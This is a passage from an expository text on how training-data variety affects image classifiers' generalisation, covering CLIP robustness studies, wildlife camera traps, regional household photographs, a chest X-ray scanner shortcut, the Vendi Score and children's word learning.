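Suppose the similarities are 0.27 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat", and t is 100, the largest value that Radford and colleagues allowed. The probability of "dog" is then 95%.

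This is called zero-shot classification, because it uses no labelled examples from the task. The name can mislead, because Radford and colleagues use it for datasets that the model has not trained on, and these may still show familiar kinds of object. CLIP had very probably trained on pictures of Dalmatians, because the researchers collected its data by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries, and these included every entry in WordNet, and so all of ImageNet's dog breeds. They kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query.

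### The 2021 results

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all of them. Seven other test sets have similar classes and include sketches, artworks, and objects photographed from unusual angles. A standard ImageNet network made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's own test images. CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other sets by up to 75%.

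Radford and colleagues then fitted a new last layer to CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other seven sets fell slightly. They did not establish why CLIP had done so well on those sets before this fitting. The reason could have been the size or breadth of the training data, the use of captions, or the fact that CLIP had not been fitted to ImageNet.

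### Captions, loss or data

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site. They trained one model on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and both had far less than OpenAI's CLIP.

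They also tried the reverse, keeping broad data while removing most of the language. They first trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then trained it as a classifier on about 1.7 million of those images, which they had labelled by searching the captions for class names. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and its effective robustness was similar. The loss function and the wording of the class texts did not explain CLIP's robustness either.

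Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution was the main cause, and that captions mattered mostly because they let people assemble varied data without labelling it. The experiments rule out the other explanations fairly convincingly. They show less clearly which property of the data helps, because ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in many ways besides variety.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of image-text pairs and found that none was best on every test. Models trained on images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on objects in unusual positions and settings.

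When the researchers combined 7.5 million pairs from Flickr with 7.5 million from LAION, a public collection of images and texts from across the web, effective robustness was between the levels for 15 million pairs from either source alone. It was still between those levels when they used all 30 million pairs. Changing the proportions moved the result smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Adding a source can therefore make the training set more varied but reduce effective robustness on a particular test, if it replaces images that were more useful for that test.

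### Removing images that resemble the test

CLIP's high scores would be weak evidence of generalisation if it had trained on copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

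This correlation could arise because common drawings are easier to classify. To test the effect directly, they found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image, then removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did only slightly worse on the corresponding tests, so near-copies could not explain most of CLIP's performance.

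However, removing the drawings that look most like a particular test sketch leaves many other drawings in the training set. A model that never sees anything close to a sketch of a Dalmatian might still learn how outlines relate to objects by training on thousands of sketches of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* tested this possibility by removing the whole style from the training set.

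### Training without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides images into natural images, which are mainly photographs and preserve fine texture, and renditions, which include sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, with a third category for ambiguous cases such as collages, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the validation images selected for each category were classified correctly, and discarded uncertain images. This left about 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition.

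The same classifiers showed how much the earlier comparison between CLIP and ImageNet networks had depended on style. At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. Even after similar images were removed, at least 6.4% of the 2023 study's LAION collection were renditions. Several test sets were also mixed, and at least 5% of their images were in the wrong category, so the researchers cleaned those sets too.

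They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. Average accuracies on the cleaned tests were:

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so within this range more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

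The 17.8% figure may even be slightly too high. In a separate check, only 95% of the images the classifier selected as natural were natural, so LAION-Natural could contain two or three million ambiguous images or renditions.

Training on photographs did help somewhat with drawings, since 17.8% is far above chance among hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added renditions step by step to photograph collections of different sizes. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. This suggests that the models had learned useful features for drawings from photographs but needed some drawings to use those features well. Similarly, in BREEDS, ResNet-50 had features that worked for the withheld subgroups but used them well only after its last layer was retrained.

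It is less clear how many renditions a developer should include. The paper's text puts the best ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1. Only an equal split agrees with both. The best ratio is also judged on the two kinds of test combined, so a developer who expects mostly photographs would want a different one.

### Adding styles other than the tested one

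LAION-Natural has almost no variety of style. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on several styles helps a model handle a style missing from its training data. They used DomainNet, which has 345 object classes in photographs and five other styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches, and Quickdraw (very simple doodles).

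For each test style, they trained CLIP models on four mixtures:

- **Photographs only.** These are mostly from ImageNet, with captions, and include all the tested classes.
- **All other styles.** The photographs plus every style except the tested one.
- **Part of the tested style.** The photographs plus 330 of the 345 classes in the tested style.
- **All other styles and part of the tested style.** The photographs, the other styles in full, and the same 330 classes in the tested style.

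The test was the same for all four. It contained only the remaining 15 classes in the tested style, among them lion, penguin, banana and saxophone, and the model had to choose among all 345 class names. The mixtures were of similar size, although the photograph-only one was slightly smaller. As an upper limit, the researchers also trained models on the fourth mixture with the 15 tested classes included in the tested style. Average accuracies over three training runs were:

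| Training mixture | Clipart | Sketches | Paintings | Infographics | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 19.5% | 34.1% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| All other styles | 27.4% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| Part of the tested style | 17.1% | 19.2% | 31.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| All other styles and part of the tested style | 27.6% | 28.1% | 34.6% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Upper limit | 36.6% | 44.3% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 51.5% |

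A model trained on clipart, paintings, infographics and doodles, but no DomainNet sketches, scored 10.6 points higher on sketches than one trained only on photographs, which closed about 43% of the gap to the upper limit. When other styles were left out of training instead, the gain closed 44% of the gap for clipart, 26% for infographics and 8% for doodles. There was no gain for paintings, perhaps because they are already fairly close to photographs. Training on varied styles can therefore help with a new style, but the size of the gain depends on which style it is.

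How much a new style helps also depends on which styles are already in the training set. Sketches and Quickdraw doodles were each among the most useful first additions for recognising clipart. But once the model had trained on sketches, adding paintings or infographics helped more than adding Quickdraw. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns similar features from sketches and doodles, since both consist mainly of outlines in black, white and grey.

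They gradually added the missing examples of the 15 classes in the tested style to see how many it would take to reach the upper limit. For every style except Quickdraw, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and reached its maximum only when all of them were included.

The overall pattern held with other image networks, a different contrastive loss, and BLIP, another method of training on images and text. Ordinary classifiers trained without captions also became more robust as the number of styles increased, but CLIP was consistently more accurate on the unseen combinations. Kempf and colleagues say that richer captions may explain CLIP's advantage. If so, language would play a somewhat larger role than Fang and colleagues found.

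### Why some sketches can make others harder

Training on sketches of 330 classes did not help a model recognise sketches of the other 15. Accuracy on those 15 was 28.1% with the added sketches and 30.1% without them. This difference is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, and for clipart there was almost no difference. The lack of any gain is still surprising, because the models had trained on far more images in the tested style.

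A likely reason is that the models learned a shortcut, inferring the class from the style. Suppose a developer adds sketches of dogs to a dog-and-cat training set, but no sketches of cats. Every training sketch then shows a dog, so the classifier may learn to treat sketches as dogs and label a sketched cat "dog". In the DomainNet experiment, the models could similarly have learned that sketches always belong to one of the 330 classes. The test images all belonged to the other 15 classes, so this rule was always wrong in the test.

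Kempf and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the sketches with sketches of classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 tested classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. With no other styles in training, it rose from 19.2% to 27.1%. A model could still associate sketches with the classes it had seen as sketches, but it could no longer choose those classes as wrong answers.

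The replacement sketches came from another collection with a different range of objects, which may also have contributed. But when the researchers kept the new sketches and gradually removed the original classes, accuracy rose consistently, as the shortcut explanation predicts. A developer who adds a new style should therefore try to add it for every class, or at least check that the style does not indicate particular labels.

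### Why the models failed on doodles

On Quickdraw, no training mixture gave more than 5% accuracy on the tested classes unless it included doodles of those classes. The models could learn to recognise doodles in general. In one comparison, the model trained on all styles scored 50.7% on doodles of classes that had doodles in its training data, and 1.7% on doodles of the other 15 classes.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions had encouraged the model to represent doodles separately from other images, because half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion". When they used only neutral captions such as "an image of a lion", the final representations of doodles became more similar to those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

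In the network's earlier layers, they then compared the features for the same class in different styles, and also the groups of neurons that most affected the model's answers. By both measures, doodles (Quickdraw) had less in common with the other styles than those styles had with one another. On a score for the similarity of these groups of neurons and the connections between them, Quickdraw averaged 0.218 and the other styles 0.268.

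If a network processes doodles largely separately, it can learn that a particular arrangement of strokes is a dog without connecting the strokes to anything it has learned from photographs of dogs. It then can't use what it has learned from photographs of lions to recognise a doodled lion. By contrast, where training on more styles improved results, the final representations of different styles shared more features, by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches.

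This evidence is correlational, like Madan and colleagues' results on neurons that respond to an object from every viewpoint. Doodles contain little texture or detail, which could cause both the lack of shared features and the poor accuracy.

### Coverage or extension

Broad training data may help by teaching features that extend to kinds of image the model has never seen, or by covering more kinds, so that fewer are new. Both happen, and the 2025 experiments give some idea of their relative importance. The model trained only on photographs lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, which supports the second explanation. Training on other styles improved results on sketches, which supports the first, although clipart and doodles share some visual features with sketches. Learned features seem to extend best to new kinds of image that are fairly close to something in the training data.

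Other work also supports the coverage explanation. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that overlap with the training data may partly explain CLIP's robustness to natural shifts, and reports that CLIP was not robust to artificially altered images. Kempf and colleagues combine the two explanations in their reinterpretation of the 2023 experiment. After images similar to the test images were removed, LAION still contained sketches of many other things, and CLIP may have combined what it learned from those sketches with what it learned from photographs of the tested objects.

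These experiments varied the style of the images rather than the subgroups within a class. Kempf and colleagues' photographs included lions, so a sketched lion combined a known animal with an unfamiliar style. Recognising a breed missing from all the training data would be a different test. The closest evidence on that is Su and colleagues' finding that pretraining on a thousand ImageNet classes hardly reduced the gap between seen and withheld subgroups, but their pretraining set was far smaller than CLIP's.

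Both 2025 studies also used much less data than the original CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss was so stable. That is plausible for a style entirely absent from the training data. But a larger web collection will usually contain more rare styles and breeds, so fewer would be absent. Outsiders often can't check which are missing, because companies have kept the training data of many such models private, including CLIP's.

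A developer whose own photographs show only poodles may not need to know which explanation of CLIP's success on Dalmatians is right, as long as CLIP recognises them. The explanation matters more for images that are scarce on the web. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images and at detecting tumours in images of lymph nodes. Those tasks may be hard for reasons other than scarcity, but a developer can't assume that broad web data has covered them.

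## Evidence from hospitals, wildlife cameras and household photographs

Hospitals, conservation projects and software companies often train a classifier on data from a few places and then use it in many others. Studies using data from these settings mostly find that accuracy falls in the new places. In one study of wildlife cameras, the error rate more than doubled at new locations, even though the species were the same. But more varied training data doesn't always help. When researchers added X-rays from a second scanner to a training set, the classifier appears to have learned to use the scanner as a clue to the disease.

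### Animals in front of new cameras

A camera trap takes photographs when heat or motion triggers it. Because it doesn't move, all its photographs have nearly the same background. If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, a classifier can learn to associate the bushes in front of that camera with coyotes.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how well classifiers recognise animals in new locations. They used 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The training photographs came from ten of the cameras on even-numbered days. One test used photographs from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days, and the other used photographs from nine cameras that were absent from training. The last camera helped the researchers decide when to stop training. The species were the same in both tests because all the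 cameras were in one region, and the overall mix of species was similar.

They used Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The error rates, leaving out photographs without animals, were:

| Input to the classifier | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the part that shows the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| The same, taking the most confident answer from each burst of photographs | 7.1% | 15.8% |

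Cropping, which removes most of the background, more than halved the error rates. But the error rate on cropped photographs was still 2.4 times as high at new cameras as at familiar ones, so the wider background can't be the only cause. Cameras also differ in lighting, angle and distance from the animals.

More photographs from the same places improved accuracy only slightly. Accuracy on cropped photographs from new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. These results are comparable with one another but not with the table. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a class needed about 500 training examples to reach a certain error rate at familiar cameras and 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. That estimate is rough because the trend lines behind it fit the individual classes poorly.

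More surprisingly, performance at new cameras also stayed stable as the number of training locations rose from two to ten. This seems to conflict with Madan and colleagues' finding that more viewpoints improve accuracy on unseen combinations. The results may differ because ten cameras cover very little of the variation among possible locations, whereas Madan and colleagues' training sets covered most of a small grid. Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten locations, but did not test this.

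iWildCam, the collection on which Ramanujan and colleagues tested the effects of pretraining, covers many more. Its training photographs come from 243 cameras and its test of new locations uses 48 others, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports. A further 32 cameras outside the training set are available for choosing between models, according to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021). Koh and colleagues report that the macro F1 score of a network with standard training was 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. So even 243 training locations left a large drop.

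The 16-point drop is not due to new scenery alone. Which animals are common also varies between cameras, and macro F1 averages only over the species that appear in a test set, so scores from different test sets may cover different species. The problem is greater when the new cameras are far away. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) reported in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically in a new region, because the backgrounds change and unseen species appear.

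### Wildlife cameras since 2018

Beery and colleagues also found that a network could locate animals almost as well at new cameras as at familiar ones when it used whole bursts of photographs. Many current systems therefore use one general network to find the animals and a second, often regional, network to name them. Naming is still harder to transfer to new locations than finding. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes a Canadian study by Schneider and colleagues in which the best model's accuracy was 95.6% at the training locations and 68.7% at new ones.

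Fergus adapted DeepFaune, an open European wildlife classifier, to 28 British classes and varied the amount of training data. Training on a random tenth of the data, 4,270 cropped images, gave a macro F1 of 0.838 on photographs from a separate citizen-science project. Training on all 42,719 gave 0.839. A random tenth has roughly the same mix of places and species as the full set, so the comparison tests quantity almost alone, and the extra images made no detectable difference. A few thousand British images were probably enough because DeepFaune had already been trained on a large European collection.

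The macro F1 on held-back images from the training collection was 0.99, but the gap between this and 0.84 overstates the effect of new places. The 0.99 is for cropped animals, while the 0.84 is for whole photographs and is also lowered by mistakes made by the network that finds the animals. For example, the system reported an animal in 848 of 2,857 empty photographs.

Broadly trained models now do well at many cameras without any training photographs from them. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, an image-text model for biology that can name more than 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps, giving it the list of species expected at each site. Its accuracy, averaged over species and periods, was above 90% at 161 sites but 50% to 80% at another 162. The model's average confidence at a site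 was only moderately correlated with its accuracy there, so it would not have reliably shown beforehand which sites the model would do well at.

Fine-tuning a model on photographs from the site where it will be used can make it less accurate there. At each of 20 cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model on everything the camera had recorded so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% without fine-tuning to 53.2% with it. One reason is that the two most common species account for about 71% of the images at a typical camera, so the model saw few examples of the others. Another is that the vegetation, weather and animals change from one period to the next. When the researchers changed only a small part of the model's weights and corrected the loss for rare species, accuracy rose to 82.2%. With the same changes and training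 data from all periods, including later ones, it reached 90.4%.

The images from a camera can therefore shift over time, even if its location was in the training data. Beery and colleagues had found that splitting the data by date made the test harder, so they avoided this shift by alternating training and test days.

Developers now often acknowledge this limitation. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes a detector for British mammals, warns that models tend to "learn the cameras as much as the animals". *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tests classifiers on three public collections that supplied none of the training images. Where possible, it calculates uncertainty by resampling whole camera sites, because photographs from the same camera are not independent.

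### Household objects in different countries

The label "coyote" refers to the same animal at every wildlife camera, but a household label can cover quite different objects in different countries. For example, "cleaning equipment" may be mostly vacuum cleaners in one collection and mostly brooms in another.

In 2022, Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues studied domain adaptation between regions of the world in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* They used two collections of photographs. Dollar Street contains photographs of everyday objects in people's homes. They used 58 of its categories, with 2,930 images from North America and Europe as the source data and 8,813 from Africa, Asia and South America as the target data. GeoYFCC contains web photographs with recorded locations and automatic labels. They removed the categories with the worst labels and kept 68, with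 about 24,100 images from North America as the source and about 59,400 from Asia, Australia and South America as the target.

They trained one ResNet-50 on the source data and another on part of the target data, then tested both on the same held-back target images:

| Collection | Trained on source regions | Trained on target regions |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 54.7% | 67.7% |
| GeoYFCC | 42.9% | 56.8% |

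Using the same test images for both networks avoids the problem that photographs from one region might be harder to classify. But the target-trained networks had more than twice as many training images, so some of their 13 to 14 point advantage probably comes from the extra images.

Prabhu and colleagues then looked for two causes, one of which was a change in surroundings. Most toothbrushes in the source photographs were in bathrooms, while those in the target photographs also appeared in many other settings. When the classifier misclassified objects in unfamiliar settings, it often relied on parts of the background.

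The other was a change in the subgroups within a category. Since nobody had labelled the subgroups, the researchers grouped images automatically by their visual features, which separated brooms from vacuum cleaners and mops. The proportions of the groups differed more between regions than between random halves of the data. Among the 40 categories where they differed most, those with larger differences tended to lose more accuracy. The correlations were 0.44 for Dollar Street and 0.39 for GeoYFCC, so differences in these groups account for less than a fifth of the variation in the loss. The automatic groups are approximate, which may have weakened the correlations.

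Unlabelled photographs from the target regions helped much less than labelled ones. In the best of four methods, the source-trained classifier labelled the target images and was then trained further on those it had labelled with at least 90% confidence. This raised accuracy by 4.1 points on Dollar Street and 2.3 on GeoYFCC, but left it 9 to 12 points below that of the target-trained networks.

Prabhu and colleagues compared groups of countries. They point out that differences in income could produce more variation within a region than between regions, but they did not study this. A training set with photographs from 60 countries could still contain few objects from poor households. The results are also from 2022 and a fairly small network, so they do not measure how well a current image-text model would recognise the same objects.

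### A second scanner as a clue to disease

Medical classifiers often train on data from a handful of hospitals. Koh and colleagues note that differences in how hospitals collect and process data can lower accuracy at other hospitals, citing studies that include Zech and colleagues' 2018 work on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Hospitals' staining methods, for example, produce different colours in microscope images of tissue. Training on data from more sources is an obvious response that can create a new shortcut.

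Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, found such a case within a single Spanish hospital. The hospital's PadChest collection contains chest X-rays from two makes of scanner, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to detect pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse.

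They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They calculated it for the whole test set and separately for each scanner:

| Training set | X-rays | Cases of pneumothorax | AUC, whole test | AUC, Philips | AUC, Imaging Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
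| Both scanners | 86,460 | 306 | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.525 |
| Philips | 43,047 | 270 | 0.652 | 0.607 | 0.666 |
| Imaging Dynamics | 43,413 | 36 | 0.546 | 0.516 | 0.569 |

Adding the second scanner's images to the Philips images raised the AUC on the whole test from 0.652 to 0.796. But the AUC within each scanner was far below 0.796, and for Imaging Dynamics it was close to chance.

This can happen when disease rates differ between scanners. In training, 0.63% of the Philips X-rays showed pneumothorax, compared with 0.08% of the others. A Philips image was about 7.6 times as likely to show the disease, so a network could lower its loss by recognising the scanner. If all the training images had come from one scanner, recognising it would not have helped predict the disease.

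The test set had the same imbalance, so a classifier could score higher by using the shortcut. Of its 77 cases, 74 came from the Philips scanner, while the healthy patients' X-rays were split about evenly between the two scanners. A rule that gave every Philips image a high score and every other image a low one would have an AUC of 0.73, even though it used no information about the lungs. A classifier that ranked all the Philips images above all the others, and ranked the images within each scanner as well as the network in the first row did, would have an AUC of 0.80 on the whole test, almost exactly what Sourget and colleagues measured. The scanner could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent improvement, although this doesn't prove that the network ranked the images in this way.

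The evidence that adding images from the second scanner made the classifier worse is weaker. The AUC on Imaging Dynamics images fell from 0.666 to 0.525, but the test included only three patients with pneumothorax from that scanner. The classifier gave all three low probabilities of disease during training on both scanners and higher ones during training on Philips images alone. The network also separated the two scanners' images among the thousands of healthy patients. Performance within the Philips images hardly changed.

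Kempf and colleagues' models had a similar problem when their training data included sketches of some classes but not others. A developer could also cause it by adding shelter photographs of many cats and only a few dogs to a set of studio photographs, even though the additions make the breeds and cameras more varied. Balancing the classes within each source, by collecting more shelter dogs or giving the existing ones more weight, would stop a photograph's source from being a clue to its class.

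### Subgroups hidden inside a diagnosis

The whole-test AUC was misleading because it combined two groups of patients that should have been scored separately. PadChest records the scanner, but a medical label can also combine kinds of case that nobody has recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined this problem in medical imaging in 2020.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube is visible on an X-ray. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with pneumothorax, 80 of whom already have a tube. A classifier finds 76 of the 80 and 8 of the other 20. It has found 84% of all cases, but only 40% of the untreated patients, whom a doctor would most want it to find. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise the tube.

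This is the same problem as in the breed example, with treated pneumothorax in place of poodles. Checking the labels for errors would not reveal it, because the pneumothorax label is correct for both treated and untreated patients. The hospital would need to record which patients had tubes and calculate the score separately for those with and without them.

### Counting kinds of image with the Vendi Score

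The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from a measure of ecological diversity, can be used to measure the variety of a dataset before training. It requires only a way to calculate how similar two examples are, so it can be used even when nobody has recorded details such as breed or scanner.

For n images, make a table K with n rows and n columns, in which each entry is the similarity of two images. Identical images have a similarity of 1 and unrelated ones a similarity of 0. (The similarity function must also meet a mathematical condition, which ensures that none of the numbers below is negative.) Divide every entry by n and calculate the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the resulting matrix K/n. They always add up to 1. Then

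Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

with 0 × ln 0 counted as 0. The sum with its minus sign is the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is larger when they are more evenly spread.

In the simplest cases, the images fall into groups, with identical images inside each group and no similarity between groups. Each group then has one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its share of the images. For four images, the results are:

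| Images | Non-zero eigenvalues | Entropy | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | ¾, ¼ | 0.562 | 1.75 |
| Two unrelated pairs of identical images | ½, ½ | ln 2 | 2 |
| Four unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ln 4 | 4 |

The score is thus an effective number of kinds. The second row contains two kinds but scores less than 2 because one is rarer. Copying every image ten times doesn't change the score, so it measures variety separately from quantity.

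The score depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Sourget and colleagues calculated it in three ways for the PadChest training set, using samples of a tenth of the images. Comparing the brightness of pixels gave 3.0, comparing the directions of edges gave 28.5, and comparing features from a pretrained network gave 5.2. None of these scores is the true number of kinds of X-ray. For a dog classifier, comparing pixels might give a higher score to photographs of one poodle in a hundred places than to photographs of a hundred breeds in front of the same wall.

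### Diversity scores and accuracy

Sourget and colleagues tested whether several such scores could identify the better of two training sets. Their first test used MorphoMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with artificial changes such as thinner strokes, fractures or swellings. They trained networks on nine sets, some with one type of digit and some with two, and tested them all on an equal mixture of five types.

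The set with only thin digits was the most varied by pixel similarity, with a Vendi Score of 38.2, but it produced one of the two lowest AUCs. A mixture of plain and swollen digits scored 27.3 and produced the highest AUC. But all the AUCs were between 0.989 and 0.994, so the task was too easy to separate the training sets clearly. The mixed sets also had twice as many images as the others.

PadChest gave a wider range of results. Besides the three training sets in the table above, the researchers used one with only male patients and one with only female patients. The Philips set had the highest Vendi Score by network features, 6.1, but the second-lowest AUC. Its Vendi Score was higher than that of the full collection that contained it, because half of that collection came from Imaging Dynamics, whose images were much alike. Across the five sets, the rank correlations between the three versions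 of the Vendi Score and AUC were only 0.3, 0 and 0.1.

Two measures did better. One compares the reports that accompany the X-rays, but its values for the different training sets were the same to two decimal places. The other, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far the features of a training set are from those of a reference set, here the test set. It needs images from the place where the classifier will be used, and it measures how well the training images match that place rather than how varied they are. Its better result agrees with the theoretical results in which error depends on the distance between the source and target distributions.

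The correlation was calculated from only five training sets, and the AUC used to rank them is doubtful because the scanner shortcut raised it for some sets. The study therefore gives little support for choosing training data by a general diversity score, but a score with a well-chosen similarity function might still work.

Sourget and colleagues also interviewed a radiology resident, who said the scanner was the main source of variety in chest X-rays, since manufacturers process the images differently. The patient's sex affects how common some diseases are more than how they look. This fits the finding that networks trained only on male patients did about as well on female patients (AUC 0.812) as networks trained on both sexes (AUC 0.802), despite having half as many X-rays.

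### Causes that change together

Field studies can show that a classifier performs worse in a new place, but they can rarely show why, because the equipment, the patients or animals, and the labelling practices tend to change along with the place.

| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues, new cameras | Region, species, overall mix of species | Background, lighting, angle, distance, camera model |
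| iWildCam, new cameras | List of possible species | All of these, and which species are common |
| Prabhu and colleagues, training regions | Test photographs, list of categories | Objects, surroundings, photographers, number of training images |
| Sourget and colleagues, training scanners | Hospital, network design | Image processing, disease rate, possibly the kind of patient |

A change in how common a disease is can lower a score even if the classifier handles every kind of X-ray as well as before. Suppose it detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 67% of the flagged patients are ill. Where only 1% have it, 15% are. A hospital that compared only these two percentages might wrongly conclude that the classifier had failed to generalise. AUC doesn't have this particular problem, because it compares ill patients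 with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each.

Labels can also differ from place to place. Prabhu and colleagues mention that an object called a "chair" in one country might be called a "sofa" in another. Two hospitals could also diagnose the same borderline case differently. A classifier that sees only the image cannot match both sets of labels in such cases, however varied its training data, so some of its apparent errors are disagreements between labellers.

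Researchers can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. Beery and colleagues did this in part by cropping the photographs, and Sourget and colleagues by scoring each scanner separately. An ecologist could go further by placing two camera models side by side at the same site. The hospital equivalent, X-raying the same patients on both scanners, would expose them to extra radiation with no medical benefit.

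## How people generalise from narrow and varied examples

People can learn a narrow concept from a narrow set of examples. When adults saw one Dalmatian with a made-up name, they usually applied the name to other dogs too, but when they saw three, they mostly limited it to Dalmatians. Limiting the name this way is reasonable if the examples are a random sample of the things it covers, but not if only Dalmatians were available.

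### One Dalmatian or three

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, asked 22 adults to help a puppet who spoke a different language. On each trial, the adults saw one or three photographs labelled with a new word, such as "fep", and then picked out the other feps from a set of 24 photographs. Eight of the 24 showed animals: two Dalmatians, two other dogs (a Labrador and a basset hound), a cat, a bee, a seal and a bear. The other 16 showed vegetables and vehicles, chosen in the same way, with green peppers and yellow trucks in place of the Dalmatians.

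For animals, the single example was a Dalmatian. Each set of three contained a Dalmatian and either two more Dalmatians, a terrier and a mongrel, or a toucan and a pig.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three- and four-year-olds, using toys and the words "blick", "fep" and "dax". The first group of 36 children chose freely from all 24 toys and tended to pick few of them. With the second group of 36, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked about each. Terriers replaced the Dalmatians, which some children in the first group had found unusually interesting.

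These are the shares of test items that the adults and the second group of children included. The labels use the animal examples, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples shown | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
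| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Adults were much less willing to apply a new word to other dogs after seeing three Dalmatians as examples than after seeing one, even though three Dalmatians fit the meaning "dog" as well as one does. They were more willing to do so when the examples were a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mongrel, but they still applied the word to very few animals that weren't dogs. Variety widened the concept only as far as the smallest familiar category that covered all the examples.

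The first group of children also applied the word more narrowly after seeing three toys of one kind, with the figure falling from 31% to 13%. Their increase from 31% to 47% after seeing three different dogs was not statistically significant. When the second group saw a single toy, the experimenter named it three times, so these children heard the word as often as when they saw three toys. The narrowing therefore depended on the number of toys they saw.

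### The size principle

When people see three Dalmatians called "feps", they tend to take the word to mean "Dalmatian" rather than "dog". Xu and Tenenbaum explain this narrowing as a response to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant "dog", three randomly chosen feps would probably not all be Dalmatians.

Let h be a possible meaning of the word and |h| the number of things it covers. If someone picks an example at random from those things, each has probability 1/|h|. For n independent picks, the probability of the examples is

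P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

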